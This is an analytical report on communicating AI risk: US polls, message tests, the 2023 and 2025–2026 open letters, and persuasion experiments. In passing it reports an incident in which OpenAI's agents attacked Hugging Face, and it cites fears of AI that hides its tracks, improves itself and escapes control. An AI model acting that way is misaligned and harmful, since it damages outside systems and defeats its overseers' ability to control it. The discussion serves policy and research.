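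An incident can also raise concern without changing anyone's view of when AGI will arrive. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed people in 2023, argues that such scares move skeptics. It says Marcus had become more worried about how hastily companies released AI but still doubted that language models were really intelligent. In 2026 he was worried again but still disputed that OpenAI's newest model was AGI.

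### Polls before and after the attack

American opinion of AI was already getting worse before July 2026. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). In June, 73% told Reuters/Ipsos that they were worried about increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023 (The Star, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*).

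Many people already feared losing control of AI in August 2025, when 67% expected it to have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a Gallup and Bentley University survey in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

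Since March 2026, Reuters/Ipsos has asked whether AI is having a negative effect on society, which comes close to a before-and-after comparison. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 36% said it was in August and 39% in September, the highest figure so far. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points, so chance could explain the whole increase. The August poll also came after the attack, and by the September poll Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and Amodei had called for slower development, so these polls cannot isolate the attack's effect.

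In polls from October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether the growth of AI carried a high risk of various harms. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives these shares.

| Share who see a high risk of | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority |
| Many jobs disappearing | 65% | Majority | Majority |
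| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% |

Extinction ranks last here too, as it did in Seismic's message test. Hacking, which was not among the six themes Seismic tested, ranks first, ahead of jobs. An account of the Hugging Face attack therefore starts from something most people in both parties already fear, and it leads naturally to the question of control.

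Control of AI may be a more familiar worry than the message test implies. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. The poll didn't make people choose between priorities, as MaxDiff does, so they could easily call several important. But the answers suggest that "human control" is a better phrase than "extinction" for introducing the subject to a general audience.

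The poll also found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". *AI scares and changing public beliefs* warned of this kind of partisan split, citing climate change, on which half the public grew more skeptical as the scientific evidence became stronger. The split on AI is much less advanced. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, overall optimism and pessimism about AI did not closely follow party. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted to slow development but not stop it.

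### Whether concern about jobs or children leads to laws on control

Even a successful campaign about present harms might produce laws that do nothing to stop a company from building an AI system it cannot control. A legislature worried about children could set an age limit for chatbots, and one worried about jobs could pay for retraining.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that separate worries can combine into broader demands, as concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security did when they became "the environment". They also argue that a law passed for a narrow reason can have broad uses. A scandal over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They say campaigners have to make this connection deliberately,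 and admit that opponents may dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

The reply works better for some measures than for others. Whistleblower protection covers an engineer who reports a dangerous experiment as well as one who reports a harmful chatbot. Designers build a safety test to find particular problems, so a test of how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager would not reveal whether it can break out of a closed network. A rule that takes effect only at release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it cannot provide compensation after a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue.

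The worked example is also about children, and the researchers give no similar example for jobs, the theme that scored best. Laws about lost jobs would naturally deal with wages, benefits and training, so a campaign that starts with jobs has more left to do to get stronger controls on AI, even if more people join it at the beginning.

Soares's objection about candor also applies to an advocate who fears extinction but talks only about jobs. The Engagious script avoids this objection by including the larger danger in the same speech.

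### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics have the opposite worry, that warnings of extinction draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* quotes it to answer it.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this worry in three experiments between February and June 2024. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject differed. In the first and third experiments, headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, but the increase on that scale was too uncertain to rule out chance.

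Belief that AI could cause immediate harms did not fall. It rose slightly in the first experiment, and there were only weak signs of a rise in the third. One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction from immediate harms, as people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

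These results also count against the strongest version of the argument from fear of death, which is that most people dismiss any message about extinction. Reading such a message made participants more inclined to believe it. But they only read headlines, and Trippenbach and his colleagues could still be right that these messages rarely lead people to act.

Oddly, participants thought existential risks less likely than immediate ones but rated the impact of both, if they happened, about the same. The scale may be part of the reason, since someone who has already given job losses a 9 out of 10 can rate human extinction only slightly higher. Participants may also not have pictured extinction very concretely.

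Supporters of both kinds of warning have welcomed the main finding. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says public debate should not be "either-or". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes extinction seriously and objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom", but it treats her evident lack of sympathy for the subject as a reason to trust the result.

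The experiments cannot show what happens in institutions. A person can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time, but a committee that has only one hearing a year and spends it on extinction cannot hold another on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

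The strategy of starting with present harms also depends on the reverse effect, in which worry about jobs or children leads to belief in catastrophe. In the CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI, but a general dislike of AI could produce that pattern without one worry leading to another. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants only headlines about immediate harms. Their article charts how those participants rated existential risks but does not discuss whether the headlines changed those ratings.

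## Agreeing on action without agreeing on beliefs

A campaign may not need its listeners to believe that AI threatens catastrophe. In the Engagious dial tests, participants backed six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. An advocate can therefore look for a single request that near-term skeptics, growth enthusiasts and alignment optimists would each accept for their own reasons.

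### Incompletely theorized agreements

Sunstein (1994) argued in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that judges who disagree about basic values manage to decide cases together by reaching "incompletely theorized agreements". They agree on who wins and on a narrow reason for it, without settling the deeper principle. In his example from outside the courtroom, three people can all support a law protecting endangered species, one because humans have obligations to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

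Sunstein advises people to argue at the lowest level of abstraction that will settle the case. This saves time, and it shows respect because nobody has to attack a colleague's deepest commitments.

People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what follows from it. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but they disagree about abortion. Legislators vote for regulation that is "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave an agency to work out what that means. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that people need to agree on abstract formulas to write a constitution and on particular practices to live under one. If people agree on outside AI audits for different reasons, someone can start hiring auditors, but if they agree only that AI risk deserves attention, they still have to decide what to do.

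Leaving the reasons out of a letter can let more people sign it. Suppose 60% of an audience think AGI may come within ten years, 70% think alignment is unsolved, and 80% favor outside audits. If the three opinions are independent, only 34% can sign a letter stating all three, while 80% can sign one that just asks for audits. In practice, people who hold one of these opinions are more likely to hold the others, so the loss would be smaller. A stated reason may also persuade someone who would otherwise have refused.

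Four texts have tried to bring together people who disagree about AI.

| Text | Request | Who signed or wrote it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Scientists, public figures and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | What anyone should do |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Scientists, religious leaders, celebrities and political figures of left and right | Who decides when the conditions hold, and how to enforce the ban |
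| Common Ground, November 2025 | Transparency, audits and other oversight | The authors of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* | Whether to slow down |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Build the tools for an international slowdown | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | When to use the tools, and for how long |

### The 2023 statement and the people who rejected it

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The organizers wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others shared their concern. TIME reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed, but *Statement on AI Extinction* notes that Meta's executives did not.

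Most Americans also agreed with the CAIS statement. Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, surveyed 2,407 adults within days of its release and estimated that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. But the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1%, and 68% worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all. Many people evidently endorsed the statement without thinking extinction was likely. This helps a text that seeks broad support, but it would be wrong to cite the 59% as the share of Americans who fear extinction.

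Rethink Priorities, the research group that ran that poll, then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts comments from the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one comment could count under several. The last column, which matches themes to the three audiences, is not part of the study.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Closest audience |
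|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | None |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Could be any |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Near-term skeptics |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | Alignment optimists |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Growth enthusiasts |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | Near-term skeptics |

The most common objection, which was not particular to any of the three audiences, was to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others named climate change, which may be why younger respondents raised other priorities more often than older ones (43% against 28%). The comparison was meant to convey how large the danger is, but it also gave people who might have supported some action on AI a reason to say no. Several people who rejected the risk of extinction still wanted someone to monitor AI carefully.

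The other audiences are only a loose match. Some respondents thought people would control AI because it can only do what programmers tell it to do. Belrose and Pope reach the same conclusion from how training works, but these respondents seem not to know that AI is trained. Evidence that a model broke its instructions might surprise them much more than it would surprise Belrose and Pope.

Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons and that its online sample does not represent the country. The study also can't show that dropping the comparison would have raised support, because that would take a randomized test.

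### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* goes much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 700 people had signed at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). A later count found 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

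Signers gave very different reasons. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who considers superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, fears for "our common humanity", and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that would "groom our kids" and sell advertising. Like Sunstein's supporters of endangered species, they did not have to accept one another's reasons.

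The signatories may not agree on what they are asking for, though. Stuart Russell calls the statement a demand for adequate safety measures and says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Someone who thinks scientists will never reach consensus can sign the same statement and take it to mean a permanent ban. The institute also defines superintelligence in two ways. In the statement's preamble, it is AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while in the press release it only has to do so on "most". A system might meet the press release's definition years before it meets the preamble's, so anyone turning the statement into law would have to choose between them.

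The institute's president, Max Tegmark, wrote to the heads of the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign because he thought competition left them unable to stop (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Eleven months later, after a year of AI accidents, Sanders and Casar introduced their bills to ban superintelligence.

### What two rival forecasts have in common

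*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* came out in the same month and describe almost opposite futures. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out where the two sides agree. It began at a CSET workshop, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

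They agreed on the following measures:

- Invest in alignment research, but treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and build controls that would work even if alignment failed.
- Keep today's AI from controlling critical systems on its own, including nuclear weapons, data centers and government decisions.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors evaluate systems during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
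- Build enough expertise in government to evaluate models and follow the industry.
- Let useful AI products spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible.
- Watch for rapid AI progress inside a company that keeps it secret, and get information about capabilities and safety incidents to the public quickly.

They still disagree about the longer term. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people do just as well, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. If AI automates AI research, the *AI 2027* authors expect an explosion in capability, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect limits such as a shortage of real-world data to hold it back. Kapoor and Narayanan also think defenses outside the model will help keep AI under control,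 while the *AI 2027* authors expect such defenses to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The joint piece leaves the two forecasts as they are and proposes measures that make sense under both. Both sides had agreed that AI might beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, so GPT-6 Astra's scores on that test gave neither side much reason to concede.

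A handful of specialists wrote the list, and none of them represents the growth enthusiasts, though an enthusiast would like the item on spreading AI products. The list also omits what some of the specialists most want, such as the verified international ban in *AI 2040*, which Kapoor and Narayanan did not co-write.

### Preparing for a slowdown that may never come

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary".

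In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi attributes the letter's broad support to three choices. The organizers asked for preparation without asking anyone to slow down yet. They wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop". They also mentioned losing control of AI without spelling out that this could kill everyone.

The signers' comments show how much disagreement those choices allowed. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will be necessary but thinks having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao thinks humanity must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, and another colleague, Micah Carroll, says the world may urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping" and promised followers who want faster progress to fight any permanent pause.

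OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the prisoner's dilemma that made this possible. Every company would prefer a general slowdown to a general race, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind, but it gives up nothing for now by asking the government to prepare a common slowdown.

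A count that Zvi reproduces put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Many employees do not work on AI models and may never have considered signing, so the low percentages don't show that the rest were opposed. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison (2026) reports a total of 1,324 signers by August 2.

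Some news coverage did not distinguish between preparing and acting. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. An enthusiast who saw only that headline would have rejected a slowdown that the employees had not requested.

### From outside audits to a halt

Outside audits are on the list that Kapoor and colleagues agreed on, and all three audiences have a reason to want them. A near-term skeptic suspects that companies exaggerate what their models can do, and an auditor can check those claims. She may also want someone to look for ordinary faults, such as poor security. An alignment optimist expects developers to fix the problems they know about, so he wants more people looking for problems. A growth enthusiast can see audits as a cheap way to reassure customers such as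 hospitals and banks, and to prevent an accident that would bring much harsher rules.

Except for the skeptics' reasons, these are mostly inferences from what each group believes. The Observer article and President Trump at least show that someone can reject a slowdown and still accept tests or outside scrutiny.

Support would shrink if the auditor could block a release as well as report on it. The optimist might accept this if he trusted the tests. The skeptic might accept it for a medical product but see little need for it for a general chatbot. Many enthusiasts would withdraw their support because, like Sacks, they would see the audit as a license that an official can delay.

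A halt to frontier training, meaning that no company may train a model more capable than today's, would lose the support of most of those who remain. The enthusiast believes a long delay would kill people. The skeptic sees little danger to prevent in the next decade. If she agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, she would rather strengthen society's defenses, which would help even if someone broke the halt. The optimist expects developers to learn from a series of slightly better models, which a halt would prevent. He may accept a temporary halt after a serious failure, as long as he knows what developers must fix before it ends.

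A stronger request can also attract new supporters. Someone who fears for her job or opposes a local data center might back a halt without any view on alignment. But these supporters could withdraw their support if a company promised jobs or built the data center elsewhere.

The four texts roughly fit this pattern if we compare the kinds of people who signed rather than the number of signatures, since anyone could sign the superintelligence statement, while Pacing the Frontier was for employees of AI companies. The heads of three leading companies signed a statement that asked for nothing specific. Tegmark expected no head of a major American developer to accept a prohibition. Amodei signed the text that asked only for preparation, and OpenAI supported it.

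The drop looks much smaller among the public. Hardin reports that in the poll the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 73% of Americans wanted robust regulation and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The nine-point gap is only a rough guide, because the institute campaigns for the prohibition and the two questions differ in more than the strength of the measures they describe. Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll found that 5% supported the current lack of regulation, and the other 95% may include people with no opinion.

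The strongest request can also reduce support for milder ones. In a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant recalls urging some potential donors to fund AI safety. The donors assumed this meant stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and were annoyed by such a "dumb idea". The participant guessed that a TIME article by Yudkowsky was a big factor. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a group with a modest request may have to explain that it is not asking for a halt.

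### Whether a text everyone can sign commits anyone

Soares welcomed the letter Pacing the Frontier as progress but thought it hid the size of the danger. The letter begins by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". In comments that Zvi reproduces, Soares responds that experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilization is 2 to 20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately.

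He also suspects that readers will take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies' systems, while signers may mean AI that hides its tracks, improves itself and replaces humanity. Soares would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Zvi prefers that wording too, but thinks many fewer people would have signed a letter that said "stop". He says the letter is deliberately ambiguous and defends that choice.

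This ambiguity goes beyond what Sunstein recommends for judges. People who protect a species for different reasons all know which species they are protecting. The employees agree that governments should build tools for a slowdown, but their agreement includes little about how to use them. One signer may picture a delay of a few months and another an indefinite ban.

Events after 2023 support the criticism that a broad statement may not commit its signers to anything. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei kept building more capable models, and Axios describes Altman as a leading proponent of AI acceleration. In January 2026 Amodei still called a substantial slowdown untenable. The 2023 statement contained no promises for them to break. But a stronger text may not bind its signers either. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop developing more powerful models for six months,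 and no major company did. Elon Musk, the most prominent signer, was quietly founding an AI company at the time, according to O'Brien.

Signers have taken further action since the 2026 letter, though not all in the same direction. Amodei called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Google, where nearly 200 employees had signed, kept releasing new models. The letter alone does not explain the restraint. The Hugging Face attack had already led OpenAI to pause some training, and Zvi describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* how people grew more alarmed when they learned that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to a shared message board.

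Supporters of modest measures reply that these build the capacity to do more later. Suppose governments need two years to set up inspections that each country trusts, but the evidence that convinces them comes one year before the danger. If they wait for that evidence, the inspections will be ready a year too late. Starting now would lose them some money and staff time if the danger never came.

How much this matters depends on what the capacity is for. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, thinks the American government could already make its own companies slow down with almost no preparation, though preparation would help. Preparation matters more for an agreement with China, which needs diplomacy and ways to check compliance. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants to begin with government expertise, transparency and stricter enforcement of chip export controls.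 The first two would make an agreement easier to verify, but the third may make China less willing to sign one.

Modest measures also differ in how well they prepare governments for stronger ones. An auditor who watches models during training learns to recognize a dangerous training run, a skill governments would need to enforce a halt. A voluntary pledge without inspectors doesn't build that skill, and it may give legislators an excuse to do nothing more.

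Two readers of Zvi's article disagreed about whether the employees had addressed the right people. One argued that such letters work when they pressure the signers' own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, but that this one instead asks for help from a government that dislikes ceding decisions to international bodies. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said such letters are very useful because officials know they are not experts and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

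Others have started to specify what the employees left open. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan consider whether the prospect of AI improving itself justifies slowing down at all. *How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project published a week after the letter, defines pacing as controlling when companies may develop AI above a specified capability level. Once a proposal names that level and the length of the delay, signers who wanted a delay of a few months and signers who wanted a ban will find it much harder to endorse the same text.

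## Whether the same message moves people with different starting beliefs

People can agree to the same request while keeping their separate beliefs, but most campaigns also want to change some of those beliefs. Campaigns may need a different argument for each audience, depending on how differently the audiences respond to the same one.

A good argument may move nearly everyone slightly in the intended direction, so that a skeptic and a worried listener both become a little more worried and stay about as far apart as before. Or the size of the shift, and even its direction, may depend on what the listener already believed. In the first case, a campaign can test several arguments and show everyone the one that does best on average. In the second, a good average may hide an audience that didn't move at all or moved the opposite way.

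### Parallel persuasion

Yale political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that groups who disagree strongly still respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. He draws on randomized experiments about taxes, immigration, gun control and other American disputes. When two groups' opinions are graphed with and without the message, the lines are roughly parallel.

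The strong form of the claim is that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock thinks a large enough experiment will easily refute this, but that the differences it finds will rarely matter in politics. The weak form is that messages do not cause backlash, where opponents become more opposed. He found no backlash in any of the experiments he reports, and he cites Porter and Wood, who tested more than fifty factual corrections and found none. He accepts that backlash has probably happened somewhere.

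An op-ed or a video advertisement typically moves opinion by only about five percentage points, and a third to a half of that shift remains ten days later.

In one of the experiments, Coppock and two colleagues had some participants read a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Senator Rand Paul proposed a flat tax, while others read nothing. Both groups then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. The researchers ran the experiment with 860 people from an online labor market and with 518 policy professionals, such as Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. The table shows how much the article changed the ratings of each party's members. The ten-day figures are Coppock's percentages converted into points.

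| Sample and time | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, at once | +1.13 | +0.54 |
| Online workers, after ten days | about +0.90 | about +0.31 |
| Policy professionals, at once | +0.52 | +0.29 |

Coppock calls this clear evidence of persuasion in parallel. Everyone moved toward the flat tax, but among the online workers, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats immediately and nearly three times as far after ten days. The immediate difference of 0.59 points, with a margin of error of about 0.49, is unlikely to be due to chance. Republicans also liked the flat tax more to begin with, so the article pushed the parties further apart. The professionals' figures are too uncertain to show whether one party moved further than the other.

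In a discussion published as *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), John Sides of Vanderbilt University asks whether persuasion still counts as parallel if a message moves one party two or three times as far as the other. For a campaign, which party moves further matters more than whether the term applies. A message that mostly moves people who already agree can raise average support while barely moving the legislators the campaign needs.

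Whether a message moves two people by the same amount depends on the scale used to measure the change. Suppose a message doubles everyone's odds that AI will cause a catastrophe. It is equally strong evidence for every listener, but if they report their beliefs as percentages, someone who started at 1% would rise to about 2%, while someone who started at 50% would rise to about 67%.

| Estimate before | Estimate after | Change in points |
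|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | +0.1 |
| 5% | 9.5% | +4.5 |
| 20% | 33.3% | +13.3 |
| 50% | 66.7% | +16.7 |
| 80% | 88.9% | +8.9 |
| 95% | 97.4% | +2.4 |

A researcher who looked only at points would conclude that the message works on undecided people and fails on everyone else. Coppock argues similarly that attitudes can move equally even when answers on a survey scale move unequally. This makes the strong form of his claim hard to refute in practice, but backlash is still easy to recognize, because an estimate that falls after an alarming message has fallen on any scale.

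### Party signals and the missing consensus

Coppock limits his claim to facts and arguments. He excludes group cues, which tell people where a party or other group stands on an issue, because these often push people in opposite directions. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less.

Messages about AI often contain both information and group cues. An advertisement might describe the attack on Hugging Face and then ask viewers to support Bernie Sanders's bill. Coppock's results give some reason to expect the description to move viewers of both parties in the same direction, but no reason to expect this of the senator's name. In the discussion with Sides, Eunji Kim of Columbia University objects more generally that most persuasive messages people now encounter contain group cues. She and Sides question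 how much experiments with bare arguments reveal about politics. Jamie Druckman of Northwestern replies that content can still matter when a cue is present.

Diana Mutz of the University of Pennsylvania asks how people can reach agreement if their views shift in the same direction by similar amounts. Andrew Little of Berkeley answers that theories of learning usually predict agreement about facts, while Druckman thinks different values will keep people disagreeing about policy. If both are right, AI audiences might agree about when AGI will arrive, or whether developers can align it, if enough evidence appears. They could still disagree about whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

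Little also thinks that people motivated to keep a belief usually discount unwelcome evidence rather than turn against it. Discounting would produce smaller shifts among opponents and no backlash, which resembles the flat tax result. So an absence of backlash doesn't show that everyone weighs evidence the same way.

Another reason for caution in applying the strong form to AI is that Tappin and his colleagues gained a good deal by matching advertisements to people on one of their two policies. Matching could have gained nothing if each advertisement moved everyone equally.

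### What climate messages add

In a large experiment on climate messages across 63 countries, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) found that the messages' effects varied with what participants already believed about climate change and with the outcome measured. A message that strengthens a belief may therefore not raise support for a policy.

Messages about AI risk probably also affect attitudes and behavior differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which studies conversations with AI systems about petitions, cites research in several fields where effects on attitudes did not match effects on behavior. Coppock and Green likewise found that changing one political attitude need not change related ones. A campaign about AI that wants people to write to legislators should therefore measure its success by the number of letters they send.

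The point about prior belief is harder to apply to AI. People have heard about climate change for decades, and many Americans know their party's position on it. Opinions about AI are newer and follow party less closely, so fewer people have a position to defend. Skeptics could therefore be easier to persuade about AI than about climate change, at least until the parties take clearer sides.

Audiences for AI risk also differ in which claims they doubt, so they don't fit neatly on a scale from believers to deniers. A near-term skeptic and an alignment optimist may give the same low estimate of the danger, but an argument about timing would move the skeptic much more, as the earlier odds example showed. Sorting listeners by overall concern, as a climate study can, would put these two in the same group and average their responses.

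### An hour at Harvard

The survey at Harvard on March 11, 2026, recorded opinions on AI risk before and after an argument. Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, which is similar to what Belrose and Pope argue. Audience questions took about another 13 minutes.

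About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

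In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares also asked attendees how much they had previously heard or read about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
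| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the effect depends on listeners' starting beliefs, because familiarity is not the same as belief. A machine-learning researcher may know the arguments thoroughly and reject them, and someone who has never read about AI may already be frightened of it. In this audience, the familiar and unfamiliar groups gave similar estimates beforehand, and those estimates did not significantly predict who shifted.

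Novelty is a simpler explanation. People who have already read a great deal about AI risk have had earlier chances to be persuaded, so an evening covering much of the same material has less room to change their views. The material may have moved them just as much when they first encountered it. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience, as one would expect of people hearing about a subject for nearly the first time.

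The finding about prior estimates is only weak support for parallel persuasion. A listener who starts at 97% has almost no room to go up, and the doubling example suggests that people near the middle will move the most in percentage points. If shifts are large in the middle and small at both ends, the correlation between starting estimate and shift can be close to zero even though the starting estimate matters a lot. With 89 people spread over seven ranges, a more detailed test would have had little data in each range.

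The figure for experts reflects changes by only two of the ten. If each moved down by one range near the middle of the scale, the average for the ten would fall by about four points. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, but they call this result tentative, and it can't show that the talk backfires with experts.

The survey had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. The audience was also far from typical. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so few of them were the kind of people advocates find hardest to persuade.

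Field assigned his texts at random, but fewer than 30 people read each one, too few to compare those who began skeptical with those who began worried.

### Ten arguments and a paragraph about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a less formal test on members of the American public, consisting of four polls with about 570 participants in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one short argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again.

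Several of the arguments are common in this debate. In one, AI is like a second intelligent species, and people dominate other animals because of their superior abilities. In another, events speed up until people no longer have time to make meaningful choices. A third appeals to expert opinion. A control text was presented in the same way but contained only the argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

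In an early poll, each argument came with counterarguments. For example, AI Impacts answered the comparison of AI to a second species by pointing out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Of the 40 people in this poll, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered their estimate had said they found the argument fairly compelling.

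AI Impacts removed the counterarguments for the main poll. After reading the arguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. Among 500 people, about 100 went up and 75 went down. If the arguments had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance around 6% of the time. The fall in the early poll is harder to attribute to chance, even with so few people.

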